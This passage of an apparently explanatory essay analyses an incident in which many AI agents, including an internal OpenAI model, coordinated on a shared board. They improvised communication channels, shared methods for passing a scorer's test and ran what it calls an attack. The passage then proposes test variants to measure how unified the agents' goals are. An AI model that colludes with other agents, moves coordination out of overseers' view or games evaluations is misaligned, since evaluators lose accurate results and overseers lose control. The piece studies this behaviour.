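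Training had probably made cooperation easier too. OpenAI believes the habit of using improvised channels grew out of exercises in which models legitimately worked together. According to its report, quoted by CyberScoop, the internal model's training was meant to advance collaboration between agents. Because the agents were already inclined to help when they came to the board, the incident is poor evidence that conflict between them created that inclination.

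The agents had nearly identical aims but still clashed over who could change a file, how long to wait and which risks were acceptable. They dealt with these clashes through ownership rules, persuasion and refusal, and nobody reported that they merged into one successor with a compromise goal. Agents with opposed aims would have had these practical problems as well as the conflict between their goals.

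A small change to the test would have set the agents against one another. Suppose the scorer had allowed only ten of the 1,200 to pass. Publishing a working method would then have helped an agent's rivals. Three possible responses would reveal different degrees of unity:

| What the agents do | What they appear to share |
|---|---|
| They stop sharing once they learn that passes are limited | A plan that had served each of them |
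| They keep sharing and help whichever agents are most likely to pass | A goal for this test |
| They make the same trade-offs in later tests, with new tasks and new members | A lasting utility function |

The actual group did not last long enough for the final comparison. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity on the board fell sharply. Later agents found the old messages and began to sign their own, so at least one of the group's rules outlasted the agents that devised it.
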